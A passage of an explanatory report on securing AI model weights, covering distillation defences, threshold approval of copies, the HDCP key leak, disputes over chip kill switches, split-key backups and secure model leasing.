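**Adding noise** means making small random changes to the probabilities or the answers. An honest customer usually asks a question once and gets the full error, but a rival may be able to average the errors out. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 results makes them ten times smaller. Enough noise to spoil a distilled copy would probably also spoil the product. Noise would also interfere with output checking unless the software generated it from the logged seed, so that the checker could reproduce it.

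**Query monitoring** looks for customers whose questions suggest they are copying the model. It leaves most people's answers unchanged, but honest heavy users can look much like distillers, because a business processing thousands of documents or a researcher running a long test also sends many similar questions. Suppose 100 of a million customers are distillers, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 90 distillers and 9,999 honest customers, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts would belong to distillers. At those rates, cutting off every flagged account would be indefensible, though slowing them down or asking for proof of identity might be acceptable.

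Monitoring each account separately also misses a rival who uses many accounts. To link accounts, the company must collect more information about its customers, including those who chose confidential computing so that the company could not read their questions. For those customers, the monitor would have to run inside the TEE and report only a warning.

The draft SL5 standard lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival could use them for distillation. Its protected network has no public customers, which rules out distillation through a public API. A company could apply this restriction to a model it keeps for its own research, but not to one it sells to the public.

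## Who holds the keys, and what happens when one leaks?

The protections described so far all enforce someone's decision about which devices may have the weights. Anyone who can make or forge that decision can get a copy without defeating the container or the encryption. Someone with the power to withhold approval can also stop a customer from running a model they have paid for.

### The chain of approval

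Suppose again that device A holds the 1 TB model and its owner wants a copy on device B. B needs its device identity key and a manufacturer's certificate for the matching public key. B also has to be on a list of approved devices, and somebody has to approve the transfer itself. The table shows how each requirement could fail in either direction. Its entries are inferences from the protocol Petrie and Aarne describe.

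| Link | How it could allow an improper copy | How it could block a proper one |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | Anyone with a copy of B's key can pose as B | If someone erases the key, B cannot prove its identity |
| Manufacturer's certificate | The manufacturer could certify a key held on a laptop | The manufacturer could revoke B's certificate |
| List of approved devices | Whoever edits the list could add the laptop | Whoever edits the list could remove B |
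| Transfer approval | The approver could allow a copy that breaks the owner's policy | The approver could refuse or fail to answer |

An improper copy normally requires every link in the chain to fail, because any one link can block it. This protection is weaker if one party controls several links, or if the list accepts every device with a valid certificate. A thief who has B's identity key may get past all four links, because the certificate and list entry are genuine and the request looks routine.

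An approval service could also cheat by swapping keys. When A asks for B's public key, the service could send its own instead, and A would then encrypt the session key for the service. If the service's operator could also tap the cable, they could read the whole file. A can prevent this by checking the manufacturer's certificate for each key, as long as the manufacturer isn't part of the fraud.

The power to update the guarantee processor overrides all four links, because someone who can sign an update can replace a rule that allows only approved recipients with one that allows any recipient.

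### One approver or several

The simplest arrangement is to let the manufacturer decide everything. Consumer devices already work roughly this way, accepting new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. For model weights, this would let a chip company authorise copies of a model it does not own. Anyone who stole the company's signing key could do the same, as could a government able to compel it to sign. The model's owner might never find out. Petrie and Aarne note that although a signature proves that somebody approved an update, proving that nobody signed another one would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

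A second arrangement is for the model's owner to run a key service, like the one that releases keys to customers' machines after attestation. This gives the decision to release a key to the party with the most to lose from a theft. The owner still relies on the manufacturer's certificates to tell a real device from a fake one, but can reduce that dependence by accepting only individually listed devices. The customer, however, depends on the owner, who could withhold the key during a payment dispute or go out of business.

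For the third arrangement, Petrie and Aarne propose that the device accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* parties, chosen in advance, have signed it. The device computes a fingerprint of the new software and checks each signature against it. It ignores signatures from anyone not on its list and counts each party only once.

For illustration, suppose each party has a 2 per cent chance of having its key stolen in a given year and is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, and that all these events are independent.

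| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year | Chance that too few parties are available at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | About 1 in 13,000 | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | About 1 in 310 million | 41% |

Requiring three of five signatures is better than relying on one party, because a single leaked key can't authorise a transfer and a single unavailable key can't block one. Requiring all five would give every party a veto. The three-of-five rule protects less in practice because real parties aren't fully independent. Five companies that keep their keys in the same product, or answer to the same government, could all fail together.

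Petrie and Aarne would let the threshold depend on the type of update. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a setting within a fixed range might need fewer signatures. An update can also change who approves later updates, so a group that reached the threshold once could remove everyone else. Designers could make some rules permanent to prevent this, but then nobody could easily fix a flaw in them.

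Collecting several signatures for every routine transfer would be slow. It would be more practical for several parties to approve the rules and the list of devices, and for an automatic service to approve transfers that comply with them.

### What the approver learns

The choice Petrie and Aarne describe between an external approval service and a local lookup table affects privacy as well as security. The service never needs to see the weights, but its operator could infer from the requests how many accelerators a company links together, when it starts a large job and how often it sends a new model to other sites. A competitor would find this information valuable. A local table leaves no such record, and Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia already supports such tables for checking attestations at disconnected sites.

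| Arrangement | What it reveals about the user | What happens when the approver is offline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's local table | Nothing about individual transfers | Transfers continue, using an ageing list |
| Manufacturer's approval service | Which devices communicate, and when | New transfers stop |
| Owner's key service | When each customer's machine requests the key, and what software it runs | Machines that already have the key continue until any lease expires; others cannot start the model |
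| Several parties approving each transfer | The same as an approval service, but to more people | Transfers continue if enough parties can still answer |

A service could reduce the harm from outages by approving transfers in advance, for example by signing a certificate that lets A send to B for a week. A two-day outage would then not matter. But if B's key leaked on the first day, A might keep sending to B for the other six days.

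### Excluding a compromised device

If device B's key leaks, the remedy is to revoke it. Whoever maintains the list of authorised devices signs a new version that excludes B, and every device that receives the new list rejects B from then on. B also has the session keys of devices that have sent it data, so those keys must be replaced. The owner can then keep the next version of the model from B.

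Revocation does not protect weights that B has already received, because anyone with a readable copy can use it without approval. The owner could order B to delete its copy, but can no longer assume that B will obey. If the owner took 30 days to discover the leak, a thief posing as B could have collected every version sent to B in that time.

Offline devices are also a problem. If device C is at a site without an internet connection and has last month's table, it would still accept B as a recipient. An attacker who controlled C's network could cause the same problem by blocking the update.

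One answer is to make permission expire. Petrie and Aarne discuss accelerators that stop working unless they regularly receive a signed licence. The licence also specifies the oldest software version allowed. Staff could bring it in on a disk, or the site could receive it through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. The accelerator also needs a reliable way to measure time. It could count the chip's operating cycles instead of using a clock, but then an operator could save up permitted time by leaving the chip idle.

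An operator could avoid an unwelcome update until its licence expires, which would be up to three months with a three-month licence. A one-day licence would cut this to a day, but an interruption of more than a day in the supply of licences would shut down honest users as well.

### When the master key leaked

HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection), which Intel developed, shows what happens when the secret at the top of the chain leaks. It protects video travelling between devices, such as from a disc player to a television, by encrypting the signal and letting each device check that the other has a licence.

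*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) explains the handshake. Each device has a public key of 20 ones and 20 zeros, and a private key of 40 large numbers. Two devices exchange public keys, and each adds up its own private numbers at the positions where the other's public key has a one. Both get the same total, which they use as a shared secret. The totals match because a central authority calculates every private key from the same secret 40-by-40 grid of numbers.

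A two-by-two grid shows both the method and its weakness. Suppose the top row is 2 and 5, and the bottom row is 5 and 3. Device A has the public key 1-0, which selects the first column, so its private key is 2 and 5. Device B has 0-1, which selects the second column, so its private key is 5 and 3. Each device uses the other's public key to select a number from its own private key. A selects its second number and B selects its first, so both get 5. But anyone who extracts both private keys has the whole grid, and can make a valid key for a third device.

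Breaking the full system required 40 suitable key pairs instead of two, and a desktop computer could then recover the grid in seconds. Crosby and colleagues found that 40 random pairs were suitable about 30 per cent of the time, while a set of 50 contained 40 suitable ones 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker could extract key pairs from devices or video software, or become a licensee. The authority sold manufacturers 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or $1.60 each.

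Somebody posted the HDCP master key online in September 2010. Prince (2010) reported in *Intel Investigating HDCP Master Key Exposure* that Intel was investigating how the key had leaked. Intel soon confirmed that the key was genuine and could authenticate a device, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*.

HDCP already had a revocation list, which players and other transmitters had to check. The licence terms allowed the authority to list a device if its private key had leaked or if the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked for it to be excluded. Revocation could work against a single stolen key, but not against someone with the master key, who could create a new identity that wasn't on the list. Crosby and colleagues also describe a fake television that repeats the player's own public key back to it and calculates the matching private key. To block that identity,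 the authority would have to revoke the genuine player.

The leak also broke the encryption. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that an eavesdropper who saw the handshake could calculate the devices' private keys, and from those the key that encrypted the video.

Intel expected HDCP to survive commercially. TechSpot's *Intel* quotes the company as saying that hundreds of licensees would keep using it and that Intel could take legal action against makers of circumvention devices. Intel also told Fox News that using the key would require building a chip. Legal action and the need for a chip would do little to protect model weights. A copyright lawsuit would not deter a state, and a thief could record an encrypted transfer and decrypt it slowly on an ordinary computer.

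However, the comparison with HDCP fails in an important way, because its designers invented their own cryptographic method to keep the circuit under 10,000 logic gates. With standard public-key cryptography, each device can generate its own private key, and the manufacturer signs only the public one. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could certify fake devices, but could not calculate real devices' private keys or decrypt their past transfers. This protection is lost if the manufacturer derives all the device keys from one secret or keeps copies of them.

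HDCP also had to let any licensed player work with any licensed television, whereas a model's owner can choose to accept only servers on a list. If the manufacturer's signing key leaked, the owner could keep using those servers while the manufacturer replaced the certificates. If the manufacturer had also used that key to sign firmware updates, the servers would need a separate way to verify them.

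### Control features and backdoors

An expiring licence helps the owner of the weights enforce a revocation, but it looks like a remote off switch to a foreign buyer. That objection became a diplomatic issue on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator it had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contain mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown (TRT World, 2025). CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that the regulator did not name the experts, and that Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors allowing remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

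Nvidia published a longer reply within a week. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies its author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that a control built permanently into a chip would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. He cites the Clipper Chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993, as a precedent. It encrypted data but let the government decrypt it using stored keys, and researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber prefers software that customers choose to install.

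His argument is strong against a secret switch that one company could use on every chip, but weaker against a published mechanism that needs several parties' approval. Nvidia already has a limited power of this kind, since it issues the certificates that attestation relies on. If it revoked an accelerator's certificate, the accelerator would still compute, but a model owner who checked the certificate would refuse to send it the model's key.

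Foreign buyers have some reason to worry about where such features could lead. The Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling by verifying where advanced chips are. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* describes an earlier, broader plan by Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, that would also have prevented chips from starting up without a proper export licence.

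Supporters and critics of the Chip Security Act cite different parts of its text. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch, which would disable chips remotely. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that the bill would also order officials to assess whether further mechanisms, including a kill switch, are needed. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the bill would make officials consider a kill switch without requiring one.

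Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that checking a chip's location does not require a backdoor, but Nvidia sees both location checks and backdoors as threats to overseas customers' trust. In March 2026, Nvidia's industry association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia representatives had told him tracking was feasible. Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

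Nvidia's software for reporting an accelerator's location was optional when first offered, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. In late 2026, the company announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its tracking software. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* also reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which had not passed by early December.

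Supporters of hardware controls want buyers to be able to inspect the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that commercial security designs are often rushed and that customers are poorly placed to judge them. They suggest building on open-source projects such as OpenTitan, with experts from rival countries demanding a reason for every design choice. Even an open design can hide a subtle weakness, and they mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A physical container is even harder to verify, because nothing equivalent to a mathematical proof can show that a wall will resist every tool.

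For countries that cannot agree on a single design, Aarne and Petrie propose two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc. Both would have to produce the same output, or the device would lock. A backdoor in one processor would then not be enough to approve a copy, although either side could still stop the device from working. The processors would also need a container that both sides trust, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplicating the security parts might raise their cost from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. They in effect accept part of the foreign buyers' objection when they reject the simpler idea of letting one bloc supply the guarantee processor for the other's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism could let the supplier restrict those chips.

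Preventing copying requires less control over a chip than many people on either side of this dispute assume. The guarantee processor must be able to refuse a transfer, and perhaps to erase one model's key when permission expires. It does not have to report where the chip is or stop it from running other models. This more limited feature would be much easier to sell abroad, though a hospital could still lose a model it depended on. Buyers would also need assurance that a later update could not extend the same mechanism to the whole chip. One option is to give them enough of the update keys to block such a change.

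## What do the controls cost legitimate users, and what do they make possible?

Controls meant to stop the theft of model weights also burden legitimate users, including researchers, data-centre operators, developers, and hospitals that can lose a model they depend on. The slowdown is a fairly small part of this burden on a well-configured server, at a few per cent for running a large model. The larger part is that people can no longer see, change or repair some of what they use. In return, developers can put models on machines they would otherwise never have trusted with the weights.

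### Research beside the weights

Someone studying how a model reaches its answers needs its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues keeps this research inside the Weight Enclave, so researchers have to run their analysis where the data is.

Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. The activations for one token would total 2 MB and take 27 minutes to export over a 10 kbit/s link. Those for a 1,000-token document would take more than 18 days. If the researcher averages them inside the enclave and exports a single list of 10,000 numbers, the transfer takes 16 seconds.

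Waiting for approval may slow the work more than the link does, because the organisation must test and sign all code before it runs in the enclave. A researcher who needs 15 attempts to fix a program might finish in an afternoon on an ordinary server. If each approval took a day, the same work would take three weeks. The researcher could instead fix the program outside the enclave, where the draft allows lower-risk models, and submit it for approval once it works. The organisation could also approve a general tool for reading activations, but a tool flexible enough for any analysis might also be able to copy the weights into its results.

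Fine-tuning fits the approval process better, because the organisation can sign one training program and let staff change the training examples. Examples from outside must first pass an automated scan and a human review, in case somebody has planted material that would corrupt the model.

The controls also make working conditions more restrictive, and some researchers would probably rather work elsewhere. People can use the protected network only in rooms where wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing are banned. Anyone who enters without an escort needs the highest of the draft's five levels of personnel clearance.

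Today's confidential mode causes a milder version of the debugging problem. Developers speed up programs by reading performance counters, which record how an accelerator spends its time. The H100 disables these counters in confidential mode because they can also leak information about the data. NVIDIA also warns that the mode's firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems.

NVIDIA offers a separate mode for this work, and the accelerator's attestation report shows when it is in use, according to the computing magazine ACM Queue. NVIDIA says attestation fails in this mode, so a key service that checks attestation would withhold the real weights. Developers can tune the program with dummy weights of the same size, but this may not help with a fault that appears only in the real model.

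A secure weight module would be more restrictive, since it might offer no way to see activations. Gekker and colleagues suggest signed error reports and limited diagnostic data that reveal nothing about the weights. These would help an engineer find a faulty module, but would not help a researcher learn why the model gave a strange answer.

### Running a machine that nobody can look inside

After a break-in, investigators often copy a machine's memory before switching it off, because the intruder's program may exist nowhere else. A TEE prevents the operator from making that copy. Gekker and colleagues list uncertainty about how to handle such incidents as one of the barriers to using confidential computing for AI.

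AI providers can contain an incident without reading protected memory, by isolating a server, revoking access to the API or returning to an earlier version of the model. To find the cause, however, they need records that the approved software made beforehand. Microsoft recommends keeping evidence of where each component came from, which helps investigators reconstruct which model acted on which data and under what rules. The designers must decide how much to record. With too little detail, investigators have to guess, but a log that included the contents of memory would give attackers a way to steal the weights.

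**Firmware updates** change a machine's fingerprint, which can cut it off from its key. The owner can avoid this by approving the new fingerprint first, updating the machines in batches and then removing the old fingerprint. During the changeover, machines with a flaw that the update fixes still pass the check. A shorter changeover reduces that risk but leaves less time to deal with failed updates. Microsoft also wants changes made on site to show up as deviations from the approved state, so a technician's emergency repair could take the model offline.

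Encryption can force a restart too. NVIDIA warns in its release notes for Hopper accelerators that transfers fail once the system runs out of nonces, numbers that must never repeat under the same key. The operator then has to restart the protected virtual machine and load the model again.

**False tamper alarms** would be common in a large data centre even if each container rarely raised one. Suppose a data centre has 72,000 accelerators in 1,000 sealed racks, and each rack raises one false alarm every ten years. The operator would get 100 a year, or about two a week. If each accelerator had its own container with the same alarm rate, there would be about 20 a day. Petrie and Aarne make infrequent false alarms a design goal but don't give a target rate.

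In the design by Petrie and colleagues, an alarm also wipes the private key the chip uses to sign its attestations. After a false alarm, the accelerator might still work but be unable to prove its identity until someone inspected it and registered a new key. The alarm circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, so a hacker who took over that processor could not wipe a whole data centre remotely. But a saboteur could still set off the alarm by drilling into the container.

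### Training across several sites

When two sites train one model together, each calculates adjustments to the weights from its share of the data. The sites normally exchange these adjustments after every training step. In the running example, each site would send the other 1 TB per step at one byte per adjustment. If a step took 20 seconds, this would happen 4,320 times a day.

The draft SL5 standard requires encrypted disks for transfers this large, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible. They speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) could instead exchange their adjustments to the model once a day by disk. Reinforcement learning may tolerate the delay better than other kinds of training, because much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which each site can do alone. But each site's version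 of the model would diverge from the others during the day, and nobody yet knows how well a leading model would learn this way.

Daily exchanges between two sites would also require 730 disk deliveries a year, and staff would have to guard and record each one. A developer could avoid these deliveries by training at a single site, if it could find one with enough power and accelerators.

Developers do not have to accept all these restrictions immediately. The SL5 Task Force wants them to be able to switch to this level of security within six months of deciding to. Suitable buildings and chips take years to prepare, but a company could postpone the daily inconvenience until one of its models justified it.

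### When the alarm erases the only key

Copy prevention is meant to leave as few usable copies as possible, but a backup is an extra usable copy. The owner can store the encrypted file on any number of disks with little difficulty, so the conflict is over backing up the 32-byte key.

If a developer keeps the only key to its encrypted model inside one sealed device, an accident could make the model permanently unusable. For example, a coolant leak could trigger the device's tamper sensor and cause it to erase the key. Backup copies of the encrypted file would not help, because no computer could try enough keys to open them. The developer would lose a model that may have cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

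A second sealed device with the same key would have prevented the loss. It needs only secure storage for 32 bytes, not an accelerator, so it could be one of the small certified devices that banks already use. But it gives a thief another place to steal the key from.

The developer could instead split the key among several people by a method called secret sharing. To let any two of them recover the key, the developer can use a line on a graph. Suppose the key is 7, the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and the line rises by 4 at each step. One person receives the height after one step, 11, and another receives the height after two steps, 15. Together they can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7. Neither can do so alone, because lines of every slope pass through a single point. To require three people, the developer would replace the line with a curve that takes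 three points to determine. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, so that a group too small to recover the key learns nothing about it.

The table shows an example in which each device or shareholder has a 5 per cent chance per year of losing what they hold, and a thief has a 2 per cent chance of copying it. In this example, these events are independent and the thief already has the encrypted file.

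| Where the key is | Chance of permanent loss in a year | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sealed device | 5% | 2% |
| Two sealed devices | 0.25% | About 4% |
| One sealed device, plus five shares of which any three are enough | About 1 in 17,000 | 2.01% |

Adding split keys to a single device makes permanent loss very unlikely and barely raises the chance of theft, but restoring service is slow because three people have to respond. If there were two sealed devices, one could take over from the other within seconds, but two devices of the same model in the same room may fail together, so the benefit depends on using different sites and preferably different manufacturers.

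A split key is most at risk during recovery. If the shareholders combine their shares on a laptop, anyone who has compromised the laptop gets the whole key. They should encrypt their shares for a new sealed device, which combines them inside. A thief might deliberately set off the tamper alarm and then present a fake replacement with a stolen attestation key, so the shareholders need to check the replacement against a list of known devices and ideally inspect it in person.

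Backups also complicate promises about the number of copies. A developer might tell a regulator that only three usable copies exist, but five people with shares of the key could use the backup to create a fourth. Deleting the model for good would require destroying enough shares that nobody could rebuild the key.

A customer running a leased model doesn't need any of this. If the customer's container erases its key, the developer still has the original and can send the key again after an inspection.

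### Lending a model without handing it over

This kind of leasing is the most direct benefit of the controls. Gekker and colleagues describe companies that must keep data on their own premises, and services that need a model close to their users to respond quickly. The developer of a closed model could serve both on hardware it does not own.

Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents a small demonstration of the idea, built with the French start-up Mithril Security. A "custodian" owns a valuable model, and a "borrower" wants to run it on its own infrastructure. The custodian wants to keep the weights hidden, measure the borrower's use of the model and be able to shut the model off.

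Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a protected program that starts on the borrower's server without a model. The custodian sends it the model only after checking the program's attestation. Before answering each query, the program checks with the custodian's server that the borrower has allowance left. If the custodian switches that server off, the program stops answering queries.

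The demonstration ran a medical model called COVIDNet inside SGX on an Intel Xeon processor. It showed that attested delivery, a usage limit and an off switch could work together on hardware that was already on sale. Mithril Security published the code and instructions for running it in Microsoft's cloud.

The demonstration did not show that the method could protect a leading model from a determined borrower. It used no accelerators and did not spread a model over several machines. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the system was not necessarily ready for use, because of its speed and because some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. An outside security firm had audited the software it was based on, but neither organisation reports a physical attack on the demonstration itself. Researchers have since extracted SGX attestation keys, and such a key would let a dishonest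 borrower obtain the file.

The off switch also makes the borrower dependent on the custodian. Every query needs the custodian's approval, so a failure at the custodian's end would stop the service. A longer-lasting allowance would reduce this problem but delay a deliberate shutdown.

The same hardware can protect a customer's data from the developer. The customer checks the attestation, then sends encrypted questions that only the approved program can read. This could let a bank use a developer's cloud service without the developer's staff seeing its documents. If the model runs at the bank instead, the bank needs to know that the developer's usage reports contain only counts, not pieces of its documents. Both sides therefore have a reason to inspect the program that handles the data.

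### The argument for wider access

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that better hardware could make it easier to spread AI widely while keeping it secure. It proposes exporting tamper-protected AI chips, along with models that run only on such chips. Foreign customers could then use capable systems without receiving a readable copy of the weights. The Future of Life Institute similarly imagines the United States leasing advanced models to its allies while keeping the allies' data confidential.

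IFP extends the argument to safety testing. An evaluator today may need the model itself, and may struggle to confirm that the developer later deploys the version it tested. A guarantee processor could sign a statement that a particular model had passed a particular test, without revealing anything else. IFP compares this to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far a car had travelled and made buyers more willing to trust them.

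IFP recommends a three-year, roughly $30 million public programme to produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then develop it further. IFP doubts that companies would build the technology quickly enough by themselves. The proposal's author helped write the flexHEG reports, so this is a supporter's case and not independent confirmation that the design would work.

The argument for these controls is strongest where a developer would otherwise refuse to supply a model. Imperfect protection may be enough if the customer is an ally or a hospital that would lose a valuable relationship by cheating. The argument is weaker for exports to a rival state, which could take its time opening the containers and would have little to lose. Securing the weights would also not stop a foreign customer from misusing the model by asking it ordinary questions.

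### Vendors, auditors and owners

**Dependence on one vendor** is already a problem. Gekker and colleagues observe that the hardware maker controls the keys in TEE-based systems by default. If a model runs only on one company's protected chips, the customer can't easily change supplier, and a flaw in those chips affects everyone who uses them. Gekker and colleagues want common attestation formats and checking tools that work across manufacturers, while IFP wants industry to build to open specifications. These measures would make switching easier, but someone would still have to certify that each device was genuine.

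**Outside audits** suffer if a model's owner uses security as a reason to keep everyone away from the model. A signed test result covers only a test planned in advance, and an auditor who finds something odd may need to look at the activations. Auditors could bring their own code into the protected area, but the owner normally decides which code to sign. Gekker and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't be able to use trade secrets to veto an assessment, and suggest vetted auditors and strict rules for handling data. Those safeguards would work only if auditors had a right to run tests without the owner's consent.

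Some object that customers lose **control of their own hardware** when they pay for a machine that enforces another company's rules. Mithril Security itself calls its protected program "an AI DRM for the custodian", after digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and games. Supporters can reply that the customer agreed to the terms and would not have got the model without them. That is a good reply if the restriction covers one model and the machine can still run anything else, but it does not justify a chip that stops working altogether, which foreign buyers also fear from backdoors. The developer could also lease the customer a sealed server along with the model, so that the customer never buys a machine it does not fully control.

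### Which measures fit where

Controls on copying don't protect weights that a developer has already published. For such models, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) investigates filtering the training data as a safeguard instead. The paper also quotes the International AI Safety Report on a benefit of publishing weights, that researchers around the world can study a model and fix its flaws.

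The right measures for weights that are still private depend on who has physical access and how much data must leave. The ratings below are judgements based on the assumption that the public service runs in a guarded data centre.

| Measure | Public service | Customer site | Laboratory's most sensitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing with attested key release | Suitable now | Useful, but weak against physical attack by the customer | Necessary but not enough |
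| List of individually approved machines | Suitable | Suitable, though the customer has a listed machine | Suitable |
| Tamper-responsive container | Useful extra protection | Most important missing part | Suitable once proven |
| Limit on outbound data | Helps mainly against sudden theft | Possible if the container enforces it | Suitable |
| Rerunning a sample of answers | Suitable | Difficult, because the answers are private | Suitable for output leaving the enclave |
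| Permission that expires | Rarely necessary | Suitable, with agreed notice before a shutdown | Rarely necessary |
| Large transfers only on physical media | Too slow for frequent updates | Suitable for delivering the encrypted file | Suitable, but hinders training across sites |
| Split-key backup | Suitable for the master copy | Unnecessary, because the developer has the original | Suitable, with recovery inside a sealed device |
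| Secure weight module, if somebody builds one | Suitable for stable models | Suitable | Suitable for running the model, but not for training or studying it |
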